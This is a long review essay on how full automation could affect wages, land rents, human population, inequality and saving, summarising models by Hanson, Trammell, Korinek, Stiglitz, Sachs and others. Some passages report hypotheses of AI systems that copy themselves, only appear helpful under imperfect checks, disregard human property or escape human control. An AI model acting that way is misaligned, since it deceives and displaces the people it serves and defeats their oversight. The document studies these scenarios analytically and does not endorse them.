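Wages in Hanson's model can also rise if some work remains exclusively human. Customers might value being served by a person, for example. If people receive 5 per cent of output for this work, growth is 31 per cent instead of 45, and output doubles every 27 months. People's share of output falls from 25 per cent to 5, a fifth of what it was, but output per person grows fivefold in less than six years. After that, wages are higher than before machine workers arrived and keep rising with output per person.

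The simplest version of the model treats machines as equally good at every human job. Hanson also considers a version in which people's advantage over computers varies by job, and computers first take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest. A person's wage then equals what a computer earns multiplied by the number of computers a person is worth in the next job computers will take. If a computer earns $1,000 a year and a person is worth 20 computers in that job, the person earns $20,000 a year.

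As computers take over more jobs, people move to work where their advantage over computers is greater, which raises wages, but falling computer prices pull wages down. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. Wages can keep rising if the number of computers needed to match one person in the remaining jobs grows quickly enough.

The change could be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, people's advantage over computers is three times as great in a job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in one a quarter of the way up. If the price of computers halves every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, computers go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years. Wages could therefore rise for decades and then fall so fast that workers have little time to adjust.

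### When growth uses up the gains from technology

Trammell and Korinek add the fixed factor explicitly and call it land. If land receives 5 per cent of income, the model is

output = A × (capital and labour)^0.95 × land^0.05

With full automation, investors can multiply everything in the brackets. In steady growth they do so at the same rate as output, so growth = technology growth + 0.95 × growth, or

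growth = technology growth ÷ land's share

Technology that improves by 1 per cent a year therefore produces annual growth of 20 per cent. Without machine workers, investors could multiply only the equipment. If equipment earned a third of income, the same improvement would produce annual growth of 1.5 per cent.

The wage, however, does not change. Each year, better technology raises what a worker adds to output by 1 per cent. But workers and equipment also increase by 20 per cent on the same land, which lowers what each worker adds by 0.05 × 20, or 1 per cent. Investors keep adding machines until the return falls to what savers require, much as the population in Malthus's theory grows until income falls to subsistence.

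The smaller land's share of income, the more the population must grow before Malthusian pressure returns income per person to its old level. In the farm economy described at the beginning, where land earned half of all income, doubling technology allowed the population to quadruple before this happened. If land earned 5 per cent, the number of workers would have to grow about a millionfold.

These results apply when technology makes people and machines equally more productive. If it improves only the machines, and they are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall. Savers still earn the same return on their investment, but it now buys more machine labour, so each unit of labour earns less. Wages in Hanson's model fall with computer prices for the same reason.

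Wages can rise if machines are slightly different from people. Trammell and Korinek's condition for this amounts to

elasticity of substitution between people and machines < 1 ÷ land's share

If land's share is 5 per cent, the elasticity of substitution between people and machines has to be below 20 for wages to keep rising, and at 20 the two are already close to interchangeable. The limit falls to 4 if land's share is a quarter and to 2 if it is half. So in an economy that depends little on land, even a small difference between people and machines may be enough to keep wages rising, provided that owners don't move their capital away from the tools people use.

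### How large the land effect is

Crowding has a surprisingly small effect on wages when land's share is small and constant. The table shows how far wages fall when the number of workers and the amount of equipment grow together, assuming perfect substitution and no improvement in technology.

| Fixed factor's share of income | Wage cut after 10-fold growth | After 1,000-fold growth | After 1,000,000-fold growth | Growth needed for a 90% cut |
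|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 29% | 50% | 10²⁰-fold |
| 10% | 21% | 50% | 75% | 10¹⁰-fold |
| 23%, as in Hanson's model | 41% | 80% | 96% | 22,000-fold |
| 50%, as in the farm economy | 68% | 97% | 99.9% | 100-fold |

A thousandfold increase in today's workforce would mean trillions of machine workers. If natural resources received 5 per cent of income, this increase would lower wages by 29 per cent, and technology that improved by 1 per cent a year would make up the loss in about 35 years. Natural resources receive less than 5 per cent today, so scarcity alone would not make wages collapse unless that share rose a great deal.

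Cheaper machine workers could still lower wages. In the earlier example without land, making them ten times cheaper lowered the wage only from 9.8 to 4.6, because the return on capital rose from 10 to 46 per cent. If land is fixed, investors eventually build so much that the return falls back to 10 per cent and the wage falls to about 1. The economy would first have to grow roughly 10¹³-fold if the land share were 5 per cent, compared with about 800-fold if it were 23 per cent. Hanson's conclusion that wages fall fully in step with computer prices therefore depends on a fixed factor being fairly important. If land matters little, cheaper machines can still halve wages, but the fixed supply of land lowers them hardly any further.

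### If nothing can replace land

Land's share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is exactly one. If it is below one, land's share rises as machines multiply, and the effect on wages is far larger. An elasticity of one half gives

output = 1 ÷ (0.95 ÷ workers and equipment + 0.05 ÷ land)

Land is fixed at 1, and workers and equipment also start at 1, so land's share is 5 per cent to begin with.

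| Workers and equipment | Output | Land's share | Wage compared with the start | Wage if land's share stayed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 48% | 89% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 2.8% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 0.04% | 71% |

A 90 per cent wage cut now requires only 44-fold growth instead of 10²⁰-fold. Output can never exceed 20, however many machines there are, so all three Malthusian outcomes eventually occur together. In practice, owners would stop building machines once they earned only their upkeep, which might happen long before the last row. Korinek and Stiglitz add that long-run growth would depend on inventions that make better use of land. Researchers would have good reason to focus on them, because land would earn most of the income.

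We can't tell from resources' small share of income today which table is the better guide. If land and machines are gross complements, land's share would be small now because land is plentiful relative to the workers and equipment that use it. Adding enough machine workers could make land scarce and raise its share.

Trammell and Korinek nevertheless think a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Rare-earth metals, which Thompson and colleagues suggested could limit growth, occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so miners could keep extracting them with enough energy. On this view, energy is not yet a fixed factor because investors can still build more solar panels.

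Very fast growth would use up that room within a few generations. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) compares current energy use with all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, which is about 8,600 times as much and includes light that never reaches the ground. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would match that amount in about 300 years. At 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, it would take 60 years. At the 20 per cent in Trammell and Korinek's example, it would take 45 years, unless energy use per unit of output fell.

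Nuclear fusion could provide more energy than sunlight, but it would also heat the planet. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long waste heat would take to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, but the warming would cause harm much earlier. By their formula, a hundredfold increase in energy use from sources such as fusion would warm the Earth by a little over 1°C.

These are extrapolations rather than forecasts, because rising energy prices would slow growth well before anyone captured all the sunlight, and collecting solar power in space would raise the limit. But the extrapolations suggest that a constant 5 per cent share for energy is a poor assumption for an economy on Earth that uses thousands of times as much energy as today's, because energy would then be a fixed factor and its share could rise steeply.

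### Rent, housing and food

Korinek and Stiglitz's claim that resource owners take all the gains is compatible with a model in which land earns only 5 per cent of income. The other 95 per cent goes mostly to people who have paid for machines and equipment, and competition limits them to an ordinary return on their investment, while landowners receive more each year without investing anything. Trammell and Korinek note that a human skill can also be a fixed factor, so people with a skill that machines could not copy would gain in the same way.

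A tax on land rent doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore argue that governments could use such a tax to compensate workers for the fall in wages without discouraging production.

People also need land to live on, so rising rents can make them poorer even if their wages do not fall. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that rich owners might take the best places in a city, leaving workers with cheaper homes and longer commutes. If rents tripled, someone who earns 100 and spends 30 on housing and the rest on other goods would need 160 to keep the same home and buy the same goods.

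Barnett makes a similar argument about food in the Epoch AI article. Landowners could use their land to grow food or to run computers. A large enough machine population might push up the price of land until people could no longer afford enough food on their wages.

The small wage cuts in the first table do not rule this out, because the table measures wages against goods in general. With a 5 per cent land share, a thousandfold increase in workers and equipment raises both output and the rent on each acre about 700-fold. The wage falls by only 29 per cent, but a worker can rent just a thousandth as much land with it. Someone whose pay would once have rented 50 acres could then afford a twentieth of an acre. Food prices would rise less than rents, since greenhouses and factories can produce food on much less land than farms. But the subsistence wage would still rise while actual wages fell,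 so people could fall below subsistence much sooner than one would expect from the wage figures alone.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) argues that automation need not raise rents. In Song's model, people divide a fixed total of resources among automated goods, land and everything else. If the price of automated goods halves and people buy one and a half times as many, they spend less on them and have more left to bid for land, so rents rise. If they buy three times as many, they spend more on them and rents fall.

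This shows that cheap goods do not automatically make land expensive, but Song's model holds total resources fixed and treats land only as something people consume. In an economy where machine workers multiply and need land themselves, total income and demand for land both grow, so rents are likely to rise even if people spend a larger share of their income on automated goods.

### Physical limits and Barnett's forecast

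Technology could keep wages up for a long time if it improved faster than machine workers multiplied. Barnett thinks this is plausible at first, because a larger workforce of people and machines would produce more inventions. But productivity could not keep growing for ever. At 1 per cent a year, it would increase about 10¹²⁹-fold in 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett expects progress to slow as it approaches physical limits, after which scarce land and energy would push wages down towards the cost of maintaining a worker.

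The energy needed for a given amount of work may cost less for a machine than for a person. People get tired, lose concentration and forget things, and evolution did not adapt them to modern jobs. Barnett argues that a machine without these weaknesses could do more work with the same energy, even if its hardware were no more energy-efficient than a human body. Once wages had fallen to the machine's energy costs, a person could not live on them.

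The argument strongly supports the claim that technological progress must end, but it gives little guidance on when. At 1 per cent growth a year, productivity would less than triple in a century. At 10 per cent, it would increase nearly 14,000-fold, and nobody knows whether physics allows that. A limit that takes thousands of years to reach matters little for wages in this century, unless AI makes research very much faster.

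But wages could fall long before progress ends. In Trammell and Korinek's model, wages stagnate while technology is still improving, and in Hanson's model, improvements in computers make wages fall. Barnett describes a more immediate danger, that computers may multiply faster than the infrastructure workers need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would require a huge amount of planning and many permits. Such a shortage could lower wages quickly, but it need not be permanent, because people can build more railways.

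Barnett guesses, without a formal calculation, that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These odds take into account rapid technological progress, laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with people, and reluctance to let AI systems run companies and governments. Scarce land has only a weak effect on wages at today's resource share, which is a reason to doubt that it could push them below subsistence by 2045. For wages to fall that far so soon, machine workers would probably have to become very cheap or draw capital away from the tools that people use.

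The forecast is only about wages. Barnett is broadly optimistic about living standards because people could live on investments, government benefits or charity. But Barnett also warns that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

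## Humans and machines as two populations sharing the same resources

When land and energy are scarce, the number of people an economy can support depends on how much land and energy machines use. Korinek treats machines as a second population, whereas the models so far treat them as investments that owners build for profit. Machines need electricity and spare parts just as people need food and housing. Both populations supply work, and both grow when each member gets more than it needs to maintain and replace itself.

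This description can apply to machines that have no desires or legal rights. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) gives the example of computer viruses, which take up resources without being conscious.

### When machines allow more people to live

Korinek's dynamic Malthusian frontier is the set of the largest combinations of human and machine populations that a fixed supply of land and energy can support indefinitely. On the frontier, one population can grow only if the other shrinks.

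Suppose that

output = land^0.3 × (people + machine workers)^0.7

with 100 units of land. Each person needs 1 unit of output to live and raise a replacement, and a machine worker does the work of one person. Without machines, the economy supports 100 people, who produce 100 units and share the rent from the land.

One more worker, human or machine, would add 0.7 to output. A machine worker therefore leaves more for people only if its upkeep is below 0.7. Korinek's general rule is that machines increase the human population an economy can sustain if

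(1 − resource share) × machine's work per unit of upkeep > person's work per unit of subsistence

With a resource share of 0.3, a machine must do at least 1.43 times as much work per unit of upkeep as a person to avoid reducing the number of people the land can support. A machine with an upkeep of 0.8 is more efficient than a person, but it uses more than it adds, so the land would support fewer people.

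The table shows the largest human population the economy can support as machines become cheaper to run.

| Machine's upkeep | Work per unit of upkeep, relative to a person | People | Machine workers | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 100 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 132 | 175 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 442 | 2,650 | 0.25 |

In the last row, a person earns only a quarter of what they need, and rent provides the rest. People are no better off than before, because the population has grown until income is back at subsistence. If there were still only 100 people, each would have about 3.6 units.

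These figures assume that people receive all the rent. If some of it pays for more machines instead, the human population is smaller. With an upkeep of 0.25, the possibilities include:

| Share of rent that people receive | People | Machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 442 | 2,650 |
| 50% | 335 | 5,780 |
| 10% | 87 | 9,170 |
| 0% | 0 | 10,160 |

With half the rent, people are still far more numerous than they were without machines, but with a tenth of it they are less numerous. In the last row, machines produce only for other machines. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs people to buy its products.

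### The iron law and its exceptions

Korinek concludes that if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and the human population both fall towards zero. He calls this the "Iron Law of Population" in his slides and lists three exceptions. People survive if they keep all the rent from fixed resources, if machines have no use for the resources that go into human goods, or if machines depend on a product that only human labour can make.

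Keeping the land rent protects the human population but not wages, which fall from 0.70 to 0.25 in the first table. In this example, people don't need all the rent. A tenth of it supports 87 people when a machine's upkeep is 0.25 and about 650 when it is 0.1, because better machines make the land more valuable. The danger is that people's share of the land keeps shrinking.

That could happen even if the law barred machines from owning anything. Korinek suggests that large technology companies may be an early form of machine population. They accumulate wealth and spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves, while their shareholders have little control. If AI systems ran such companies, rent that legally belonged to people might still go into more machines.

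Humans and machines are unlikely to avoid competing for long by using separate resources. Machines could use deserts or orbits, where few people want to live, but solar panels and data centres can also stand on farmland, and computers and homes already draw on the same power grids.

Machines still depend on human labour, since people build the chip factories and repair the power lines. Full automation would end this dependence by definition. Consumers might still pay for human priests or athletes, but that would not satisfy Korinek's condition, because machines can reproduce without them. Therefore, only one of the three protections, keeping a share of the resources, could plausibly last under full automation.

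### How the race might unfold

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how people might lose to machines in a competition for resources. Machines would become more productive and cheaper to reproduce, while human biology would hardly change.

At first most people would gain, because machines would produce many things people want and would mainly need materials such as silicon, which people have little other use for. Programmers and owners of intellectual property would do especially well, although people without useful skills might already be losing income. Rising average living standards at this stage would not be evidence against a later decline.

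As machines multiplied, they would compete with people for land and energy, and people with little income besides wages could no longer afford enough of either. Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population would probably decline through fewer births, not starvation. Parents would decide they could not afford to have enough children to replace themselves and still give each one the space, education and prospects they wanted. This fall in births would be hard to distinguish from the low birth rates that many countries already have for other reasons.

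As a remedy, Korinek and Stiglitz propose stopping people from selling their holdings of scarce resources. A family that owns land can keep using it however expensive land becomes. For energy, which people use up, the equivalent would be a permanent right to a certain amount each year, or a cash income that rises with resource prices. They call the result a human "reservation".

People would be tempted to sell their land because they may be less patient than machines and because machines could earn more from it. Suppose an acre is worth $1,000 a year to a family and $5,000 a year as a data centre site. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the family could sell it for up to $100,000, though it is worth only $20,000 to them. The sale makes them richer if they invest the money, but if they spend it, their grandchildren will inherit neither the land nor the proceeds.

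A ban on land sales would not help people who own no land, so governments would first have to give them some. The ban would also have to cover 99-year leases and loans secured on land, which can have almost the same effect as a sale. It would work only if machines obeyed it. Korinek and Stiglitz compare people asserting ownership over a far more intelligent AI to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

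### Would dependence on people make machines helpful?

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how much protection people would get from machines' need for human help. In its model, AI systems compete to make copies of themselves. A system can spend some of its resources on helping people or spend everything on copying itself. Occasionally a failure of shared software or hardware hits every copy at once, and people choose which copies to restore. Helping people is therefore a kind of insurance, because it slows a system's copying in normal times but improves its chances of being restored after a failure.

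If people offer no reward except restoration, competition favours systems that spend this share of their activity on helping people:

p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each generation of AI, and c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up when it helps. The variable s is how accurately people restore helpful copies rather than selfish ones, and h is how well AI can restore itself compared with how well people can. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero.

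Suppose failures have a 2 per cent chance and helping takes 10 per cent of resources. With perfect accuracy and no self-repair, the helpful share is 20 per cent. It drops to about 8 per cent if people choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 86 per cent. Even with perfect accuracy, the share falls to zero once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

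People may die out even if AI sometimes helps them. If each helpful act benefits human population growth as much as a selfish one harms it, and AI's influence grows without limit, people can survive only if at least half of AI activity is helpful. In the example, the helpful share never exceeds a fifth. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually shrinks to nothing.

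But Lo and Zhao show that AI cannot drive the human population to zero if it can't restore itself at all. As the human population declines, AI systems recover less well from failures and their numbers fall too, which relieves the pressure on people.

People might not do their part in the arrangement, however. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort and benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. If the checks are imperfect and the penalties for selfish systems are severe, competition may also favour systems that only appear helpful.

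Lo and Zhao's model supports Korinek's view that human labour protects people only while machines need it, and implies that this protection may weaken well before full automation. It can't predict how fast this would happen. It has no land, food or family budgets, and Lo and Zhao simply assume that helpful AI raises human population growth, that selfish AI lowers it, and that the human population would grow steadily without AI.

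### Low birth rates and selection

That last assumption looks doubtful today. In many countries women have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep a population stable, and Japan's population is already shrinking. In Korinek's model, low fertility is good for living standards provided people keep their land, because 100 people then live on 3.6 units each instead of 442 people on 1 unit each.

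But fertility may not stay low. Some communities have much larger families than others, and if their children do the same, these communities will make up a growing share of the population. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann made a similar argument about religious groups in 2010.

A simple calculation suggests how long this might take. Suppose 1 per cent of people belong to a community that doubles every generation, while everyone else shrinks by a quarter. The total population falls by about half over four generations, then passes its original size in the seventh. If three in ten of the community's children leave and have small families like everyone else, recovery takes about 12 generations, or more than 300 years.

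Selection could eventually end low fertility, but only if parents reliably pass the preference for large families to their children. It would also be slow compared with the growth in machines, whose numbers could double in a year or two. So low human fertility could easily last throughout the period when machines first become numerous.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, doubt that large families would dominate once most income came from capital, because parents with many children would leave each of them less. The descendants of people who started out rich, saved most of their income and took neither too much nor too little investment risk would dominate instead.

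They add that redistribution could reverse this. If governments limited inequality, having many children would no longer make each child much poorer, and parents would not need to pay for an education that led to a well-paid job. Groups with high birth rates could then become the majority more easily than they can today. An equal income for everyone might bring back Malthus's original problem, with a growing number of people sharing the rent from the same land.

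### Who would own the machines?

In Hanson's models, as in the example of the 100 landowners, human income can rise steeply while wages collapse. Whether this would help most people depends on how widely they share ownership of machines and resources, or the income from them.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but most people to become vastly richer anyway. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

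Barnett and colleagues compare humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6 per cent of the country's workforce. Migrants do most of the work, while citizens get minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Barnett and colleagues also point out that rich countries have raised public social spending from less than a tenth of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent. They calculate that if full automation made the American economy ten times larger, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

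That would cost about $40 trillion a year, or roughly 13 per cent of an economy ten times today's size. Social Security now costs about 5 per cent of GDP. The plan is affordable, but it requires voters to secure a larger share of output for pensions when nobody needs their work.

The comparison with Qatar is also less reassuring than it seems. Citizens there do well because they have a legal claim on the country's income, much of which comes from gas, and because they control the state. The migrants, who have no such claim, live on their wages. After full automation, a person without property or a generous government would be in the migrants' position, but with far more productive competitors. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people with almost no capital might even starve, but they consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies and say much less about everyone else.

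Trammell and Patel expect wealth to become far more concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When capital needed workers, accumulating more of it lowered its return and raised wages, which limited inequality, but machine workers would remove that limit.

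The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for company shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house would contribute little to an economy of robots and data centres. If income came to depend on the kind of capital that firms own, it would be much more unequal than in any country on record.

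Small differences in returns would then widen the gap further. If one family's wealth grows by 12 per cent a year and another's by 10 per cent, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's grows sixfold over a century. Private companies make such differences more likely, because usually only large investors can buy into them early. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, cite related work by Bond and Kremens (2023) on how unequal barriers to finance affect who gets the income as automation approaches completion.

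Inequality between countries could also grow. Poor countries have been catching up by giving their workers better equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel argue that this would stop working if labour were no longer scarce, and that each country's income would then depend mainly on the capital it already had.

Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share of income could fall a long way without reaching zero. It reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or if capital can grow for ever without its return falling too low to attract savers. Scarce land and machines that quickly become obsolete would both lower that return.

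These are good reasons to doubt that the labour share would reach zero soon, but inequality could become extreme even if it didn't. If the share fell from 60 per cent to 10, nine tenths of all income would go to owners, and many people own almost nothing. Full automation also means something close to perfect substitution of machines for labour.

Other replies question whether people would remain the owners of capital. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi objects that Trammell and Patel assume machines far more capable than people would respect human property. If AI systems could own capital, they would invest it better than people and end up with nearly all of it. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson also finds it implausible that such capable AI would remain subject to human control and today's property law.

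*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, cited in a reader's reply to the essay, gives a reason why even secure property might not be enough. New technology keeps creating new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know sooner than people which ones were worth buying. People could keep everything they own today, and their share of total wealth could still shrink towards zero. In Korinek's model, they could cope with this if they kept a steady share of the land, but not if they had to sell it to pay for other things.

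### Taxing capital and scarce resources

Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They admit that it would slow growth, because growth in a fully automated economy depends on saving. The tax would also be hard to enforce. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, investors who put all their new money into a low-tax country need about a decade to build up twice as much there as in a high-tax one, but less than a year if capital earns 100 per cent.

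Albrecht's main objection is that such a tax would hurt workers if it came before full automation. Suppose a third of income goes to owners of capital and the rest to workers, and savers require a fixed return after tax. A 20 per cent tax on income from capital then reduces the amount of capital by 28 per cent and wages by 11 per cent. Workers lose wages worth about 7 per cent of the original output, while the tax raises only 6 per cent, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

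This calculation is of little use for an economy in which wages are only a small share of income, because people would have little left to lose in wages. The best time for a capital tax therefore depends on how far automation has gone. Trammell and Patel also suggest taxing large inheritances, which may discourage saving less than taxing the capital of the living. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a simple model of full automation. It could support the poor, but it would not stop wealth from becoming more concentrated.

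Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxes on land rent, which would not slow growth or drive capital abroad. Trammell and Patel object that taxes on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, about 5 per cent of income worldwide. Taxes of that size would barely reduce the fortunes of people who owned the machines.

An equal share of all resource rent could still prevent destitution. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 5 per cent of it would give each person about $700, or $7,000 in an economy ten times as large. The payment would also rise automatically with the price of land and energy, so it would cover the cost of using an equal share of the resources, however expensive they became. It would therefore have much the same effect as Korinek and Stiglitz's reservation, without forbidding anyone to sell.

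Tax officials would have to separate the value of land from the value of the buildings and irrigation on it, and rich countries would have to share the revenue with poor ones. Each person's share would shrink if the population grew. But thezvi argues that the choice of tax hardly matters unless people stay in control of such a rich economy, in which case a very small tax of any kind can keep everyone in comfort.

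### When machines can pay for their own growth

Human workers also contribute to the economy by saving. Edhan and Hellman use the term "breakaway" for the point at which automation could continue without workers' savings. This happens when the owners of equipment and machine workers save enough of the income these assets earn to replace what wears out and pay for further automation.

Suppose output is 100, equipment earns a third of it, owners save 30 per cent of their income, and continued automation requires investment of 15. Owners save 10 from their equipment income, so the other 5 must come from workers' savings. Once machine workers earn 16.7, owners' income reaches 50 and they can save the full 15 themselves. Human workers still earn half of all income at that point, so breakaway can come long before full automation.

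More automation can strengthen this independence even if it makes the economy less productive. If more automation lowered output to 98 but raised machine workers' earnings to 22, owners would save 16.4 instead of 15, and people's earnings would fall from 50 to about 43.

People's wages can rise as machine workers multiply. In Edhan and Hellman's model, if equipment earns a third of income, adding machine workers raises people's total pay when the elasticity of substitution between people and machine workers is below 3 and lowers it when the elasticity is higher. This assumes that the amount of equipment and the set of automated tasks stay fixed.

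Before breakaway, automation that lowers wages may also reduce the savings that pay for more machines. After breakaway, a machine population could keep growing on the income it generated, even if people had nothing left to save.

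## Models in which automation lowers saving, demand and output

Breakaway is possible only if the owners of machines save. If they spend everything they earn, better machines can leave an economy with less capital than before. A separate group of models produces a similar result for the opposite reason, that owners spend too little.

### Saving out of wages

Economists study the first possibility with overlapping-generations models. In the simplest kind, people live for two periods of about 30 years each. The young own nothing, so they work and save part of their wages. The old live on their savings and spend them all before they die. The next generation's capital is therefore whatever today's young save from their wages.

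Suppose 100 young workers earn 10 each and save half. The next period's capital is then 500. If cheaper robots cut the wage to 6, that capital is only 300.

*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) combines this kind of saving with robots that work without people. As in Trammell and Korinek's economy, the robots draw capital away from the tools that people use. The table applies the model to the 100 workers. Equipment earns a third of the income from human production, capital lasts for one generation, and the return is everything a unit of capital yields in that time.

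| Stage | Capital | Return per unit | Wage | Output | Each young person spends | Each old person spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 500 | 1.00 | 10 | 1,500 | 5 | 5 |
| Robots arrive | 500 | 2.78 | 6 | 1,989 | 3 | 13.9 |
| One generation later | 300 | 2.78 | 6 | 1,433 | 3 | 8.3 |

The people who are old when the robots arrive do very well, because they saved from high wages and now earn a high return. Output jumps by a third. But the young, who earn a wage of 6, can save only 300, so a generation later output is lower than before the robots arrived. It stays there because each later generation earns and saves the same amount.

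Lower output does not necessarily make later generations worse off. The economy in the last row needs less of its output to replace worn-out capital, and total consumption is 1,133 instead of 1,000. People have less when young and more when old. Sachs and colleagues assume that a given percentage change in consumption matters equally to rich and poor. On that assumption, better robots harm later generations if

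saving rate < equipment's share ÷ (1 − equipment's share)

When equipment's share is a third, the right-hand side is one half. The people in the table save exactly half, so their gains in old age just make up for their losses in youth. If they saved less, everyone who started work after the robots arrived would be worse off.

As a remedy, Sachs and colleagues test taxing the capital income of the old and giving the revenue to the young. In the table, the old receive 1,389 when the robots arrive. If the government gave 400 of that to the young, each young person's income would return to 10 and together they would again save 500. Output would stay at 1,989, and each old person would still have 9.9 to spend, almost twice as much as before. In one simulation by Sachs and colleagues, a tax of about 70 per cent leaves every generation better off. The tax does not discourage saving in their model,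 because the young always save the same fraction of their income, but real savers might respond differently.

Sachs and colleagues also consider an economy in which people spend part of their income on services that only people can provide. Small improvements in robots can still do harm, but large ones start permanent growth, because rich retirees bid up the price of those services, so wages rise and the young save more. If people save 30 per cent and spend half their budgets on human services, a robot must yield about 7.6 times its cost over a generation, or roughly 7 per cent a year, to start this growth. Full automation would rule this out unless customers still insisted on human service.

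### Poorer when young, richer when old

Sachs and Kotlikoff had already described a similar decline in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012). In their model, machines replace unskilled young workers but make skilled older workers more productive. The young divide their savings between machines and their own training, so lower wages leave the next generation with less of both.

When machines suddenly become ten times as productive, output rises from 18.1 to 51.9 but later settles at 22.7. The wage of the young falls from 5.1 to 2.0. Only the generation already old at the time gains.

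"Misery" needs some qualification, since output ends up a quarter higher than it began. Judging from the figures, later generations consume 1.0 instead of 2.6 when young, but 20.6 instead of 13.0 when old. Their loss comes from being poor in youth and rich in old age, rather than from a poor economy. By Sachs and Kotlikoff's measure of lifetime wellbeing, it is as bad as losing a fifth of one's consumption at every age.

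Their remedy is a one-off levy of about a fifth of the machines owned by the old. The government keeps these machines in public ownership and pays the income from them to each new generation of young people. Everyone gains, including the old people who paid the levy, because the remaining machines have become so much more productive.

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models automation using computer code instead of machines. Programmers are in demand at first, but long-lasting code competes with new code. For example, once a chess program can beat everyone, few people will pay for a better one. Programmers then move into services that only people can provide, wages fall in both kinds of work, and the young save less.

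*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas, 2026) describes a simulation of this model in which people save a fifth of their income and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70 per cent. National income rises by 7.8 per cent, then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting point. Capital shrinks by 65 per cent and wages fall by 25 per cent. But if people save 85 per cent of their income, the same change in technology makes them permanently better off.

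Benzell and colleagues find that redistribution can prevent the decline if the government aims it at the right generations and skill groups. They warn that cruder policies, such as forcing firms to make their code open source, could make matters worse.

### Automation without growth

In Trammell and Korinek's model of endogenous automation, saving can sustain growth once machine workers are worth building. Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, keep the same kind of production but let only wage earners save, and that growth disappears. Machine workers cap wages, which limits how much each young person can save, so capital per worker stops rising.

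Adding a second working period, in which people also earn investment income, does not change the result. Everyone still starts with no assets and leaves no bequest, so what they save over their lives depends on their wages. If general technology improves, the economy grows at the same rate, but automation adds nothing to that growth.

Gasteiger and Prettner also test a tax on robots, with the revenue going to workers. The tax encourages investors to buy ordinary equipment instead, which raises wages and therefore saving. Output rises slightly at low tax rates and falls at high ones, but no rate restores growth. People are best off with a rate of 55 per cent.

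The gains from the tax are well under 1 per cent of output, but robots make up less than half of 1 per cent of the capital in this simulation, so it gives little indication of what a robot tax would do under full automation. Gasteiger and Prettner add that the tax would work only if most large economies adopted it together, because robots could otherwise move abroad, and that it might slow innovation.

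### Who does the saving?

The decline in these models depends on the assumption that owners of capital spend all of it before they die. If they saved some of their income or left some of it to their children, falling wages need not reduce investment. In the first table, the old receive 1,389 when the robots arrive. If they left 200 of that to their children, who then invested it, capital would stay at 500.

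Gasteiger and Prettner find that their economy stagnates even with bequests, but this result depends on the low productivity they assume. In one version, each generation passes on 37.5 per cent of everything it has, including the income from its own inheritance. At the assumed productivity, a unit of capital returns only about 0.53 units in total over a generation, so each inherited unit adds only 0.2 units to the next bequest. If capital returned more than 2.67 units over a generation of 25 years, or about 4 per cent a year, each bequest would be larger than the last and growth could continue indefinitely.

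The same low return also explains why growth in Gasteiger and Prettner's model requires parents to care more about their children than about themselves. If the return were above about 2 per cent a year, caring about both equally would be enough. Gasteiger and Prettner argue that assumptions about saving, which make little difference in most growth models, matter a great deal for automation. They stress that they are not predicting stagnation.

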